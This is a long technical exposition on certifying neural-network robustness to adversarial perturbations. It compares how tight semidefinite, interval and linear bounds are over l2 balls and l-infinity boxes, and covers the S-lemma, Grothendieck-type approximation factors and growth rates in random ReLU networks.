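# Certified robustness under ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations: how tight semidefinite bounds are, and what that does to accuracy

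## What a robustness certificate proves, and over which region

A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that a neural network's output stays below a stated limit for every input in a stated region. People want such proofs because of adversarial examples, which are inputs that the network misclassifies even though they differ very little from ones it classifies correctly. Random testing can miss them. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) trained a network on an artificial problem with 500 input coordinates and found no errors on 20 million random test points, but a directed search still found inputs that the network misclassified. A certificate, unlike random testing, covers every input in its region. The tightness of the bound depends on the shape of the region and on the method used to compute it, and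 these two choices interact.

### The worst-case problem

The networks in question are ReLU networks. Such a network takes a list x of d numbers and passes it through several layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(y) = max(0, y), to every entry separately. With m hidden layers and x₀ = x,

xₖ = ReLU(Wₖxₖ₋₁ + bₖ) for k = 1, …, m, and f(x) = cᵀxₘ + c₀.

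The worst-case problem is to find the largest value of f(x) over all x in the region. For a classifier with more than two classes, f is the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right one, and the network is robust on the region if this maximum is negative for every wrong class. With two classes, a single output and a threshold are enough.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proves that even approximating the maximum of a ReLU network within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it for every network unless P = NP. Exact methods exist, but in the worst case they search through exponentially many combinations of on and off neurons.

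An attack gives a lower bound on the maximum of f over the region. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at some point in the region and repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that increases f, moving back into the region if a step has left it. The point where it stops is a permitted input, so the value of f there cannot exceed the true maximum, but it may well be lower. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a small network that classifies handwritten digits, where every pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. After 200 steps of PGD with ten random restarts, the network still classified an image of an eight correctly, but an exhaustive search found a permitted change that made the network classify it as a two.

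A relaxation works from above. It swaps the problem for an easier one with a larger set of candidate solutions. Every real input remains a candidate, so the maximum can rise but cannot fall. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, states the condition for soundness: the relaxation may let in fake activations, which no real input produces, but it may not lose a true one. Together the two approaches give

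attack bound ≤ true worst case ≤ certified bound.

Suppose the limit is 0. A certified bound of −0.2 proves the property, and an attack bound of 0.1 refutes it. If the attack reaches −0.5 and the certified bound is 0.3, the question remains open. Zhang (2020) explains in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* that either the certificate is too conservative or the network has a weakness that no attack has found yet. Zhang also warns that a network trained to satisfy an overly conservative certificate becomes overly cautious and performs worse.

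Here, the gap means the certified bound minus the true worst case. When a network is too large to compute the true worst case exactly, researchers subtract the attack bound instead, which can overstate the gap but never understate it.

### Two regions with the same radius

The ℓ2 ball of radius ε contains every input whose straight-line distance from the centre is at most ε. The ℓ∞ ball of the same radius is a box containing every input whose coordinates each differ from the centre's by at most ε. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc and the ℓ∞ ball is the square around it.

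In high dimension, the ℓ∞ box of radius ε is far larger than the ℓ2 ball of the same radius. A corner of the box differs from the centre by ε in every coordinate, so its ℓ2 distance from the centre is ε√d. At d = 100 and ε = 1, the corners are at distance 10, while the ball extends only to distance 1. The box has 2¹⁰⁰ corners, about 10³⁰. The ball touches the box only at the midpoints of its 200 faces and fills about 2 × 10⁻⁷⁰ of its volume.

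| d = 100, ε = 1, centre at zero | ℓ2 ball | ℓ∞ ball (box) |
|---|---|---|
| Condition on x | squares of all coordinates add up to at most 1 | every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 |
| Largest distance from the centre | 1 | 10 |
| Largest value of x₁ | 1 | 1 |
| Largest sum of all coordinates | 10 | 100 |

The same ε therefore gives different regions under the two norms. The ℓ∞ box would fit inside the ℓ2 ball only if its half-width were cut from 1 to 0.1. Zhao counts the norm and the radius among the modelling assumptions, and different uses call for different choices. Limiting how much each pixel may change gives a box. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) note in *SDP-CROWN* that researchers commonly model changes in what an image depicts by passing an ℓ2 perturbation through a generative network.

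The last two rows of the table give exact maxima, with no relaxation involved. For the sum of the coordinates, the true worst case is ten times higher over the box than over the ball, while for a single coordinate it is the same. Because a certificate's looseness is the gap between its bound and the true worst case, a higher certified bound over the box does not by itself mean a looser certificate.

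### The semidefinite relaxation, step by step

What makes the worst-case problem difficult is the kink in the ReLU function. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced z = ReLU(y) by three conditions:

z ≥ 0, z ≥ y, z(z − y) = 0.

The condition z(z − y) = 0 forces z to equal either 0 or y, and the inequalities z ≥ 0 and z ≥ y leave only the larger of the two. If y = −2, then z ≥ 0 rules out −2, so z = 0. If y = 3, then z ≥ y rules out 0, so z = 3. Together, the three conditions are equivalent to z = max(0, y). But the first condition multiplies variables with each other, which makes the problem non-convex, meaning that a point halfway between two permitted solutions may not be permitted.

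The next step turns the products into variables of their own. Take a network with one hidden layer, z = ReLU(Wx + b), and collect the number 1, the inputs and the hidden values in a single column vector v = (1, x, z). Further layers only make v longer. Now form the matrix P = vvᵀ, the table of all pairwise products. With one input and one neuron its rows are (1, x, z), (x, x², xz) and (z, xz, z²). Write P[xz] for the entry that stands for the product xz, and likewise for the others. The three conditions for neuron j become

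P[zⱼ] ≥ 0, P[zⱼ] ≥ Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ P[xᵢ] + bⱼ, P[zⱼ²] = Σᵢ Wⱼᵢ P[xᵢzⱼ] + bⱼ P[zⱼ].

All of them are linear in the entries of P, and so is the output of the network.

A matrix of the form vvᵀ is positive semidefinite, which means that uᵀPu ≥ 0 for every vector u; here uᵀPu is the square of uᵀv. It also has rank one, since every row is a multiple of the same vector. Conversely, any positive semidefinite matrix of rank one with a 1 in its top left corner has the form vvᵀ for some v that begins with 1. The matrix problem is therefore equivalent to the original problem, and, as Zhang points out, all of its non-convexity comes from the rank condition. Dropping only that condition gives a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex problem that solvers can handle in polynomial time. Its maximum is a certified bound. Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026), in *(DNN)^2*, call this relaxation the canonical SDP and compare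 their own tighter one with it.

Zhang reads P as a table of inner products between vectors. The number 1 becomes a unit vector e. Each variable also becomes a vector, and its value is the signed length of that vector's projection onto e. The rank-one condition forces all the vectors onto the line of e, and dropping it lets them point in other directions. For example, take one neuron, z = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. At x = 0 the true value of z is 0, but the SDP relaxation also accepts the matrix with rows (1, 0, ½), (0, 1, ½) and (½, ½, ½), in which P[x] = 0, P[x²] = 1 and P[z] = ½. This is a fake activation, because no real number has the value 0 and the square 1. It doesn't change the bound here, since the largest z is 1 with or without it, but in larger networks such points can lift the certified bound above the true worst case.

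The region enters the SDP in one line. For a region centred at zero, that line is

- for the ℓ2 ball, trace P[xxᵀ] ≤ ε², where the trace is the sum of all the entries P[xᵢ²]: one constraint;
- for the ℓ∞ ball, P[xᵢ²] ≤ ε² for each i: d constraints.

Raghunathan and colleagues worked with the box and noted that a different kind of attack changes only the constraints at the input layer. The ball limits the total squared length of the d input arrows to ε², while the box applies that limit to each arrow separately, so the total can reach dε². At d = 100 and ε = 1, the limits on the total are 1 for the ball and 100 for the box. Fake activations need arrows with spare length away from the line of e, so this difference may affect tightness. For quadratic functions, at least, the same relaxation is exact on a ball and only approximate on a box.

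Practical versions also add layer bounds, which are known lower and upper limits l and u on each hidden neuron, in the form P[zⱼ²] ≤ (l + u)P[zⱼ] − lu. These constraints shorten the vectors that represent hidden neurons and tighten the certified bound. P has a row for every input and every neuron, and the computation grows roughly with the cube of the number of rows. In 2025, Chiu and colleagues judged SDP solvers computationally prohibitive beyond about 10,000 neurons.

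### Interval and linear bounds

Two other kinds of bound take less computation and don't use the matrix of products. Interval bounds track a lower and an upper limit for each neuron. In the scheme of Gowal and colleagues, a layer Wx + b sends the midpoint μ of the incoming ranges to Wμ + b and their half-width r to |W|r, where |W| holds the absolute values of the weights. ReLU then acts on both ends of each range. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but it ignores any connection between neurons. Raghunathan and colleagues give a small example with two inputs between −1 and 1 and the neurons z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Each neuron can reach 2, so the interval bound on z₁ + z₂ is 4. But no single input brings both to 2, and the true maximum of the sum is 2.

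Linear bounds use two lines for each neuron, one above the ReLU function and one below it over the neuron's range. In the example, the upper lines are z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and z₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. Adding them gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ x₁ + 2, and so a bound of 3. The SDP bound is lower still because the matrix relates the two neurons through their shared inputs. Linear bounds are nonetheless the usual tool on large networks. The verifier α-CROWN propagates them backwards, layer by layer, from the output to the input and tunes the slopes of the lower lines.

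Linear bounds suit the ℓ∞ box better than the ℓ2 ball. In *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace this to the way α-CROWN builds its lines, which must hold over a box even when the region is a ball. In d dimensions, the smallest box around a ball reaches √d times as far from the center, so the lines have to allow for points outside the ball. When the region is itself a box, this loss does not arise at the input. In November 2026, they still described methods of this family as highly effective for ℓ∞, and tight, scalable verification for ℓ2 as a significant open challenge. Whether the box is the harder region therefore depends on the method.

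### Small regions around data points, and one region for a whole class

Most work on certificates concerns small regions around individual data points. Gowal and colleagues, for instance, let each pixel of a handwritten digit change by up to 0.1 or 0.3, and each colour value in a small photograph by up to 8/255. The method attempts a separate proof for the region around each test image. The usual score is certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that the method proves robust.

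Soletskyi and Dalrymple (2024), in *Training Safe Neural Networks with Global SDP Bounds*, instead seek a single proof over one large region that contains a whole class. Their motive is the control of physical systems, where a safety property has to hold at every state in a large safe set. As the region grows, more neurons are on in one part of it and off in another, and interval and linear bounds work poorly for these neurons. The standard remedy is to cut the region into pieces and bound each one separately, but halving a 100-dimensional box just once along every coordinate yields 2¹⁰⁰ pieces.

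Soletskyi and Dalrymple used the concentric spheres of Gilmer and colleagues as a test problem. Every data point lies at distance 1 or 1.3 from the origin, with equal probability, and the label records which. To draw a point in d dimensions, one takes d independent normally distributed numbers, divides the resulting vector by its length, and multiplies by 1 or 1.3. Gilmer and colleagues say they chose 1.3 arbitrarily. The problem is useful because a perfect rule exists (for example, compare the length of x with 1.15) and the experimenter can choose the dimension. It is still not trivial for a network. The 500-dimensional network that passed 20 million tests had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 50 million points. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error that the attack found was on average only 0.18 away. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random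 points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

The box version replaces the spheres with the surfaces of two boxes, with half-widths 1 and 1.3. The certified region is the solid ball or solid box of radius 1, which contains the entire inner class. Negative outputs stand for that class, so the maximum of f over the region must be at most 0. A network that meets this requirement classifies every possible point of the inner class correctly. The outer class cannot have the same guarantee. Soletskyi and Dalrymple explain that an SDP bound over the outer sphere holds throughout the solid it encloses, including the inner class, so the two requirements together would force the output to zero everywhere. Any loss of accuracy from the guarantee therefore appears on the outer class.

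In the training experiment, accuracy fell as the dimension d rose, but only in the box version. A widening SDP gap would explain this, but so could two other differences. The box is a far larger region than the ball at the same radius. The label in the box version also depends on the largest coordinate rather than on overall length, and a network may find that rule harder to learn. We therefore need to establish whether the certified bound moves away from the true worst case on the box as d grows while staying close to it on the ball. If it does, we also need to establish whether the cause is the norm, the relaxation, or the combination of the two.

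## Theory for quadratic functions: exact on a ball, approximate on a box

Quadratic functions are the simplest functions for which the SDP relaxation can go wrong. Take

q(x) = xᵀAx + 2bᵀx,

where A is a symmetric d × d matrix and b is a vector. A network with one hidden layer and quadratic activations computes a function of this kind plus a constant, and a later section describes how researchers train such networks with certificates. The relaxation has two unknowns, the vector x and the matrix of products X = P[xxᵀ]. The SDP maximises

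trace(AX) + 2bᵀx

over all x and X such that X − xxᵀ is positive semidefinite and X meets the same region constraints as before (trace X ≤ ε² for the ball, Xᵢᵢ ≤ ε² for each i for the box). There are no hidden neurons here, so any gap comes from the region and the way the SDP describes it.

### One constraint: the S-lemma

Let f and g be quadratic functions, with g positive at some point. By the S-lemma, f(x) ≥ 0 holds wherever g(x) ≥ 0 if and only if there is a number λ ≥ 0 with

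f(x) ≥ λg(x) for every x.

One direction is immediate, because wherever g is at least 0, λg is too, and therefore so is f. The other direction, that a suitable λ always exists, is surprising.

To certify that q stays at or below t on the ball, set f(x) = t − q(x) and g(x) = ε² − ‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the ordinary length of x. The bound t is then valid exactly when, for some λ ≥ 0,

t − q(x) − λ(ε² − ‖x‖²) ≥ 0 for every x.

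The quadratic function must now be non-negative everywhere, not only in the region. This holds exactly when the matrix with rows (t − λε², −bᵀ) and (−b, λI − A) is positive semidefinite, so finding the smallest such t is also an SDP. This SDP is the dual of the relaxation above, and its optimal value is the true worst case.

Jeyakumar and Li (2013), in *Trust-Region Problems with Linear Inequality Constraints*, trace this exactness to a hidden convexity in the problem, and their proof contains a short argument for it. Let λ now be the largest eigenvalue of A, and suppose it is positive. (If it isn't, q is concave and the problem is easy anyway.) Define

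F(x) = q(x) + λ(ε² − ‖x‖²).

F is concave. It is at least as large as q inside the ball and equal to q on the surface. Let v be an eigenvector for λ. Along the direction of v the quadratic terms of F cancel, so F changes linearly. Starting from any maximum of F in the ball, one can therefore move along v or −v without lowering F until one reaches the surface, where F = q. So F and q have the same maximum over the ball. The SDP cannot exceed it either. A − λI has no positive eigenvalues and X − xxᵀ has no negative ones, which gives

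trace(AX) + 2bᵀx ≤ xᵀ(A − λI)x + 2bᵀx + λε² = F(x).

The certified bound is thus exact for every A, every b and every dimension. When b = 0 it is simply λε².

### Why d constraints break the argument

A second argument for exactness also shows what fails on the box. Let b = 0, let X be an optimal solution of the SDP, and let z be a Gaussian random vector with mean zero and covariance X. The average of zᵀAz is trace(AX), which equals the SDP's value S. The average of ‖z‖² is trace X, which is at most ε² on the ball. So some z satisfies zᵀAz ≥ (S/ε²)‖z‖², and rescaling it to length ε gives a point in the ball where q is at least S.

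One rescaling is enough on the ball because there is only one constraint. On the box, the same rescaling must bring all d coordinates within ±ε, so the largest coordinate determines how far z shrinks. The others end up well inside the box, where they contribute less than they could.

Three coordinates are enough to produce a gap. Take ε = 1 and

q(x) = −2(x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃).

This function is larger when the coordinates have opposite signs, but three numbers cannot all have opposite signs to one another. The true worst case on the box is therefore 2, reached at corners such as (1, 1, −1). The SDP replaces each coordinate with a vector of length 1, and three such vectors can point 120 degrees apart. Each product is then −½, which gives a certified bound of 3. The largest eigenvalue of A is 1, so on the ball of radius √3, which passes through the corners of the box, the true worst case and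 the certified bound are both 3. The three box constraints therefore do not lower the certified bound below the one for the ball.

Adding even one constraint to the ball can make the relaxation inexact. In a one-dimensional example from Jeyakumar and Li, restated here as a maximisation, the function is x² − x and the constraints are x² ≤ 1 and x ≥ 0. The true maximum is 0, but the relaxation allows x = 0 together with X = 1, as in the earlier example with one neuron, and so reaches 1. Jeyakumar and Li prove that the relaxation stays exact on a ball with added linear constraints if the multiplicity of the extreme eigenvalue of A is at least one more than the number of independent constraints. A box can never meet this condition, because its sides involve d independent directions and no d × d matrix has an eigenvalue of multiplicity d + 1.

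Quadratic functions are hard to maximise exactly over a box by any method, not just with SDPs. The Max-Cut problem shows why. It asks for a division of a graph's vertices into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between the groups. Give each vertex the value 1 or −1 according to its group. An edge between vertices i and j then contributes (xᵢ − xⱼ)²/4, which is 1 if the edge runs between the groups and 0 otherwise. The sum over all edges is a convex quadratic function, so its maximum over the box lies at a corner, and every corner corresponds to a division of the graph. An algorithm that could maximise quadratic functions exactly over a box would therefore solve Max-Cut, which is NP-hard. *Grothendieck-type inequalities in combinatorial optimization* (Khot and Naor, 2011) reports that approximation is limited too, since no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee an error factor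 below 13/12 on the box unless P = NP, even for the bilinear functions discussed below.

### How far off the SDP can be on the box

On the box, the SDP has guarantees that limit the ratio of the certified bound to the true worst case. These guarantees depend on the type of function, and all of them assume b = 0 and a region centred at zero.

The smallest factor applies when A is positive semidefinite, so that q is convex. Set ε = 1, solve the SDP, draw the random vector z as before, and keep only the sign of each coordinate. This always gives a corner of the box. For two coordinates i and j, the product of the signs is on average (2/π) arcsin Xᵢⱼ. Applying arcsin to every entry of X gives a matrix that exceeds X by a positive semidefinite amount, because the power series of arcsin has no negative coefficients. For a positive semidefinite A, the average value of q at these random corners is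 therefore at least 2/π times the SDP's value. At least one corner does as well as the average, and so

certified bound ≤ (π/2) × true worst case,

with π/2 ≈ 1.571. Khot and Naor note that no smaller constant works for all such matrices. The argument also yields an attack, since every random corner is a permitted input.

Bilinear functions have the form xᵀAy, where x and y are separate groups of coordinates, each in its own box, and every term multiplies one coordinate from each group. Here the best possible factor is Grothendieck's constant, K_G. It is the smallest number for which the SDP's value never exceeds K_G times the true maximum, whatever the size and entries of A. Its exact value is still unknown. In 2011 Khot and Naor could place it only between 1.676 and 1.783. Saha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *New Lower and Upper Bounds for the Grothendieck Constant*, proved that

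6π/11 ≤ K_G ≤ 1.7818…,

where 6π/11 is about 1.7136, so the first decimal is 7. They found the bounds with the help of an AI research system. Earlier lower bounds came from constructing matrices with a large gap. Saha and colleagues instead studied the rules that turn the SDP's vectors back into signs. An earlier theorem of Naor and Regev shows that a family of such rules, called Krivine schemes, comes arbitrarily close to K_G, so a limit on what every scheme in the family can achieve is also a lower bound on K_G.

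For a general symmetric A with zeros on the diagonal, the worst ratio grows like log d. The random vector z shows why it grows no faster. On average zᵀAz equals the SDP's value, but z may lie outside the box. The largest of d standard normal numbers is typically about √(2 ln d). Dividing z by this amount brings it roughly into the box and divides the value of q by 2 ln d, which is about 9 for d = 100. A more careful argument handles the few coordinates that remain outside. Khot and Naor also report a matching lower bound, with a ratio of order log d for some matrices.

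The approximate S-lemma extends this kind of guarantee from the box to any intersection of ellipsoids with a common centre, where the logarithm of the number of ellipsoids replaces log d. Control engineers use the lemma for the same purpose as a robustness certificate. For example, *Robust affine control of linear stochastic systems* (Kotsalis and Lan, 2018) uses it to bound quadratic functions over every disturbance in such a set.

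A linear term usually puts a function in the general case. On the box, replacing 2bᵀx with 2x₀bᵀx, where x₀ is an extra coordinate between −1 and 1, does not change the maximum. The new function is purely quadratic, but if b ≠ 0 its matrix is not positive semidefinite, so the factor π/2 no longer applies directly, even if A is positive semidefinite.

The ratio can reach order log d only when many coordinates interact with one another. These interactions form a graph with one vertex per coordinate and an edge wherever A has a non-zero entry. If k colours are enough to colour the vertices so that no edge joins two of the same colour, then the worst ratio is at most of order log k, according to results that Khot and Naor collect. Bilinear functions need only two colours, so their worst ratio stays bounded by a constant however large d becomes.

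### Between the ball and the box

The ℓ2 ball and the ℓ∞ box belong to one family. The ℓp ball of radius ε contains every x with

|x₁|ᵖ + … + |x_d|ᵖ ≤ εᵖ.

The ℓp ball is round at p = 2 and expands towards the box as p grows. The relaxation's constraint becomes Σᵢ Xᵢᵢ^(p/2) ≤ εᵖ. This is convex for p ≥ 2, so the relaxation can still be solved in polynomial time.

The guarantee worsens steadily along the way. *Some Applications and Limitations of Convex Optimization Hierarchies* (2025) credits the factor to Steinberg and to Kindler, Naor and Schechtman. For a general A with a zero diagonal it is γₚ², where γₚᵖ is the average of |g|ᵖ for a standard normal number g. Khot and Naor describe this constant as sharp and give a smaller one for positive semidefinite A, which uses p* = p/(p − 1) in place of p and takes the reciprocal. The two formulas give these values:

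| p | General A, zero diagonal | Positive semidefinite A |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (ball) | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.37 | 1.22 |
| 4 | 1.73 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 3.94 | 1.48 |
| ∞ (box) | order of log d | 1.57 |

For large p the general factor is close to p/e, where e ≈ 2.718, but in a fixed dimension d it levels off once p reaches ln d. The ℓp ball then contains a copy of the box shrunk by a factor of e, so raising p further changes the region little. The factor on the box is therefore of order log d. For the 784 pixels of a small handwritten digit, ln d is about 6.7.

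For p < 2, Khot and Naor show that the same relaxation would be exact, but its constraint is no longer convex, so nobody can rely on solving it. They list as open whether any polynomial-time algorithm achieves a constant factor for 1 < p < 2. The ℓ2 ball is therefore the only member of the family for which the relaxation is both exact and convex.

### A random matrix: constant ratio, growing gap

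These factors describe the worst matrices, but a random symmetric matrix gives an idea of the typical case. Its entries above the diagonal are independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/d, and its diagonal entries are zero. For large d, its eigenvalues spread over the interval from −2 to 2.

Over the ball of radius √d, the maximum of xᵀAx is d times the largest eigenvalue, or about 2d, and the SDP gives the same number. The box with half-width 1 lies inside this ball and touches it only at the corners. Maximising xᵀAx over those corners is the physics problem of finding the lowest-energy state of a spin glass (a disordered magnet). The Parisi formula puts the true maximum at about 1.526d.

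Two simple calculations bound that value from below and above. Keeping only the signs of the eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue gives a lower bound of about (4/π)d, or 1.273d. The value at each of the 2ᵈ corners is normally distributed with variance about 2d, so the largest cannot be much above 2d√(ln 2), or 1.665d. The true maximum over the box is therefore clearly below 2d.

The certified bound, however, stays at about 2d. It cannot be higher, since the ball contains the box. To show that it is not much lower, we take the unit eigenvectors v for the largest 1% of the eigenvalues, add the matrices vvᵀ and multiply the sum by 100. The eigenvectors of a random matrix point in random directions, so they spread almost evenly over the coordinates, and each diagonal entry of the result is close to 1. After a tiny rescaling, this matrix is feasible for the SDP on the box, even though it combines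 many directions and so does not correspond to any single corner. Its value is d times the average of the eigenvalues used, about 1.92d. Using a smaller share of the eigenvalues brings the value closer to 2d.

| Region | True worst case | Certified bound | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball of radius √d | 2d | 2d | 0 | 1 |
| Box of half-width 1 | 1.526d | 2d | 0.474d | 1.31 |

For large d, the absolute gap on the box grows in proportion to the dimension, from about 474 at d = 1,000 to about 4,740 at d = 10,000, while the ratio stays at 1.31. As in the example with three coordinates, the d separate constraints give a bound barely tighter than the single constraint of the surrounding ball.

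Whether the ratio or the absolute gap matters depends on the limit to be proved. Suppose that q must stay below some limit T and that a training method can scale q down. A true worst case just below T would be safe, but to pass the SDP test it must come down to T/1.31. If the ratio is the same in 10 dimensions as in 10,000, so is this proportional reduction, and it would not explain an accuracy that falls as d rises. The absolute gap matters when the function also contains a large constant term that nearly cancels q. In the example with three coordinates, the true worst case is 2 and the certified bound is 3. Adding 6 to the function raises them to 8 and 9, which lowers the ratio from 1.5 to 1.125 but leaves the gap at 1. Subtracting 2.5 instead gives −0.5 and 0.5, so a certificate with the limit 0 fails although the property is true. A constant ratio is therefore only partly reassuring for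 a classifier, whose output must stay on one side of a threshold.

### Whether another algorithm could do better

For several types of function, no polynomial-time method can offer a better guarantee on the box than this relaxation does, assuming P ≠ NP. Some of these results originally also assumed the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed and OpenAI proved with AI in 2026.

The conjecture concerns systems of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ ≡ c (mod p), where c may differ between equations. The conjecture was that, for a suitable p, it is intractable to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies nearly all the equations from systems in which every assignment satisfies almost none. OpenAI released the proof in October 2026. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), which examines the release, reports that the computer-checked Lean proof runs to 475 files and covers the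 full statement. The proof gives a polynomial-time translation of the logic problem 3SAT into such systems, so distinguishing the two kinds of system is NP-hard. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that the conjecture implies that improving even slightly on the SDP's approximation is NP-hard for many optimisation problems.

Raghavendra and Steurer showed that, under the conjecture, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor below K_G for bilinear functions on the box. Now that the conjecture is proved, this result requires only P ≠ NP, and it holds even though the exact value of K_G is unknown. For positive semidefinite A on ℓp balls with p between 2 and ∞, Khot and Naor also report that improving on the known factors is hard under the conjecture, and this too now requires only P ≠ NP.

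Hardness results for two other factors predate the proof. For positive semidefinite A on the box, Briët, Regev and Saket (2014) showed in *Tight Hardness of the Non-commutative Grothendieck Problem* that beating π/2 is NP-hard. They state the result for the square root of the quadratic function, so their factor is √(2/π). For a general A on ℓp balls with p strictly between 2 and ∞, γₚ² was also known to be the best possible factor unless P = NP. Max-Cut, a special case of the positive semidefinite problem, has a smaller factor, about 1.14. OpenAI's release contains a separate proof that beating this factor is NP-hard, according to *OpenAI Math* (2026), a catalogue of the results.

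The general case on the box is less settled. Khot and Naor report that an algorithm with an approximation factor of (log d)^γ, for any γ below 1/6, would solve an NP-hard colouring problem much faster than most researchers believe possible. This leaves a gap between (log d)^(1/6) and the SDP's factor of log d, which the Unique Games proof does not close.

All these hardness results concern guarantees that hold for every matrix, so a slower or more elaborate relaxation may still give a much better bound for a particular matrix.

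### A box inside the network

The same constants appear in small neural networks, but there the semidefinite bound is no longer exact on the ball. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, studied the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a network's output per unit of change in its input. Within the region, the output can change by at most this constant times ε, so an upper bound on the constant gives a certificate.

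A network with one hidden layer computes f(x) = uᵀReLU(Wx + b). For a fixed pattern of on and off neurons, its gradient is Wᵀdiag(u)y, where yⱼ is 1 if neuron j is on and 0 if it is off. Wang and colleagues maximise the size of this gradient over all patterns y, including those that no input produces. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the size is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. Writing each absolute value as the entry times a sign makes the problem bilinear, so the SDP's factor is K_G. A 2018 defence for two-layer networks, described in a later section, uses essentially the same SDP. For ℓ2 perturbations, the size is the ordinary length. Its square is a positive semidefinite quadratic function of y, so the factor is π/2 for the square and √(π/2), about 1.25, for the length.

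The ℓ2 bound is therefore no longer exact, although the input region is still a ball. Every neuron can be on or off, so the SDP has to handle a separate constraint for each neuron, as it did for each of the box's d constraints above. The bound is still tighter for the ball, with a factor of at most 1.25 compared with at most 1.78 for the box, and neither factor grows with the number of inputs or neurons.

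## Theory for ReLU networks: how the bounds grow with dimension and radius

The SDP relaxation is exact for every quadratic function over a ball. A ReLU network adds constraints for each hidden neuron, and no comparable formula exists for the relaxation's gap. Theorists have instead worked out how fast the bounds grow in networks with random weights, and when the relaxation is exact in some small cases.

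Soletskyi and Dalrymple proved two theorems about growth. Their networks have random starting weights of the kind used before training (Xavier initialisation): a neuron with a inputs draws its weights and its bias independently and uniformly from the interval between −1/√a and 1/√a. The region has radius ε and its centre at zero. The input dimension d and the hidden width h (the number of neurons per layer) go to infinity together with a fixed ratio, while the number of layers stays the same. Then, with probability one,

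- the SDP bound over the ℓ2 ball is O(1 + ε);
- the SDP bound over the ℓ∞ box is O(ε√d);
- linear bounds are Ω(εd) over either region, for a network with one hidden layer and no biases.

Here O(·) means "at most a constant times" and Ω(·) means "at least a constant times". The constants may depend on h/d and the number of layers, but not on d itself.

### How the SDP proof works

The proof tracks Tₖ = trace P[xₖxₖᵀ] from layer to layer, starting with T₀ for the input. If each variable is represented as a vector, Tₖ is the total squared length of the vectors that represent layer k's variables.

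For a neuron with z = ReLU(y), the relaxation keeps the condition P[z²] = P[zy]. The squared length of the vector z therefore equals its inner product with the vector y, so z cannot be longer than y. The proof uses no other property of ReLU.

Between layers, the weights combine the arrows and the biases add multiples of the unit arrow e. Let ‖W‖ be the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch a vector. The arrows that enter layer k then have a total squared length of at most (‖Wₖ‖√Tₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖)², and since ReLU lengthens none of them,

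√Tₖ ≤ ‖Wₖ‖ √Tₖ₋₁ + ‖bₖ‖.

The output of the relaxation is cᵀP[xₘ] + c₀, which is at most ‖c‖√Tₘ + c₀. Without biases, chaining these inequalities from the output back to the input gives

certified bound ≤ ‖c‖ · ‖Wₘ‖ ⋯ ‖W₁‖ · √T₀.

By random-matrix theory, a random matrix of this kind with b rows and a columns has a norm close to (√a + √b)/√(3a). This is 2/√3, or about 1.15, for a square hidden layer and (1 + √(h/d))/√3 for the first layer. The norm ‖c‖ is close to 1/√3. None of these grows with d as long as h/d is fixed. The biases contribute a constant, which is the 1 in O(1 + ε).

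The region enters the proof only through √T₀, which is at most ε for the ball and at most ε√d for the box.

The proof therefore uses only the box's limit on the total across coordinates, not its limit on each coordinate separately. The ball of radius ε√d drawn around the box has the same limit on the total, so substituting ε√d for the radius in the ball result gives the box result. The factor of √d between the two results thus reflects how much further the box reaches, and does not show whether the relaxation handles boxes badly.

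### The true worst case grows too

The gap also depends on the true worst case. For a network with one hidden layer and no biases, f(x) = cᵀReLU(Wx), we can write down a good attack directly. Let g = Wᵀc. Since ReLU(y) = (y + |y|)/2,

f(x) = ½gᵀx + ½cᵀ|Wx|,

where |Wx| holds the absolute values of the entries of Wx.

Over the box, the first term is largest at the corner x = ε·sign(g), where it equals ε/2 times the sum of the |gᵢ|. Each gᵢ is a sum of h random products and is roughly normal with standard deviation 1/(3√d), so their absolute values sum to about 0.27√d and the first term is about 0.13ε√d. In the second term, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, leaving a value of order ε. The true worst case over the box is therefore at least about 0.13ε√d. Over the ball, the first term is largest in the direction of g, and the same calculation gives a worst case of at least about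 ε/6.

The true worst case cannot be much higher than this. By the contraction principle, a standard result on random sums, replacing ReLU with the identity cannot lower the average of the maximum over random draws of the weights. Without ReLU, the function is gᵀx, and its maximum is twice the first term. For large d, the true worst case therefore lies between about 0.17ε and 0.33ε on the ball, and between about 0.13ε√d and 0.27ε√d on the box.

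In their experiments, Soletskyi and Dalrymple set h = 3d. The proof then limits the SDP bound to about 0.91ε on the ball and 0.91ε√d on the box. This bound is at most 5.5 times the true worst case on the ball and at most 6.9 times on the box, in any dimension.

The absolute gap, by contrast, is at most 0.74ε on the ball, so the theorem proves that it stays bounded as d grows. On the box, the upper bound is 0.78ε√d, which for ε = 1 is 7.8 at d = 100 and 78 at d = 10,000. The actual gap could be much smaller.

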